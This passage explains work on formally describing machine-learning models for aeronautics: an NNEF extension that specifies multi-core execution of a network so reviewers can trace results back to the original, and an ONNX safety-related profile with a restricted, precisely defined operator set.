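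Gauffriau and colleagues (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, extended another interchange format, NNEF, to deal with this. The extended format describes how the network runs as well as what it calculates. Engineers can use it to divide the work between processor cores so that a reviewer can trace the result back to the original network. In the generated code, the cores wait for one another at fixed points before exchanging data. The divided version runs faster than a sequential one and preserves the network's meaning. Gauffriau, an Airbus engineer, also contributed to the white paper by Delseny and colleagues.

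Gauffriau and colleagues also report that a working group had formed to write an ONNX profile for aeronautics. The work has since continued within the ONNX project as a safety-related profile, which aims to define a limited set of operations precisely enough for critical systems. This would leave a converter and a compiler less room to interpret the same file differently. It would also make shared mistakes easier to find, because engineers could check both paths against the written definition as well as against each other.
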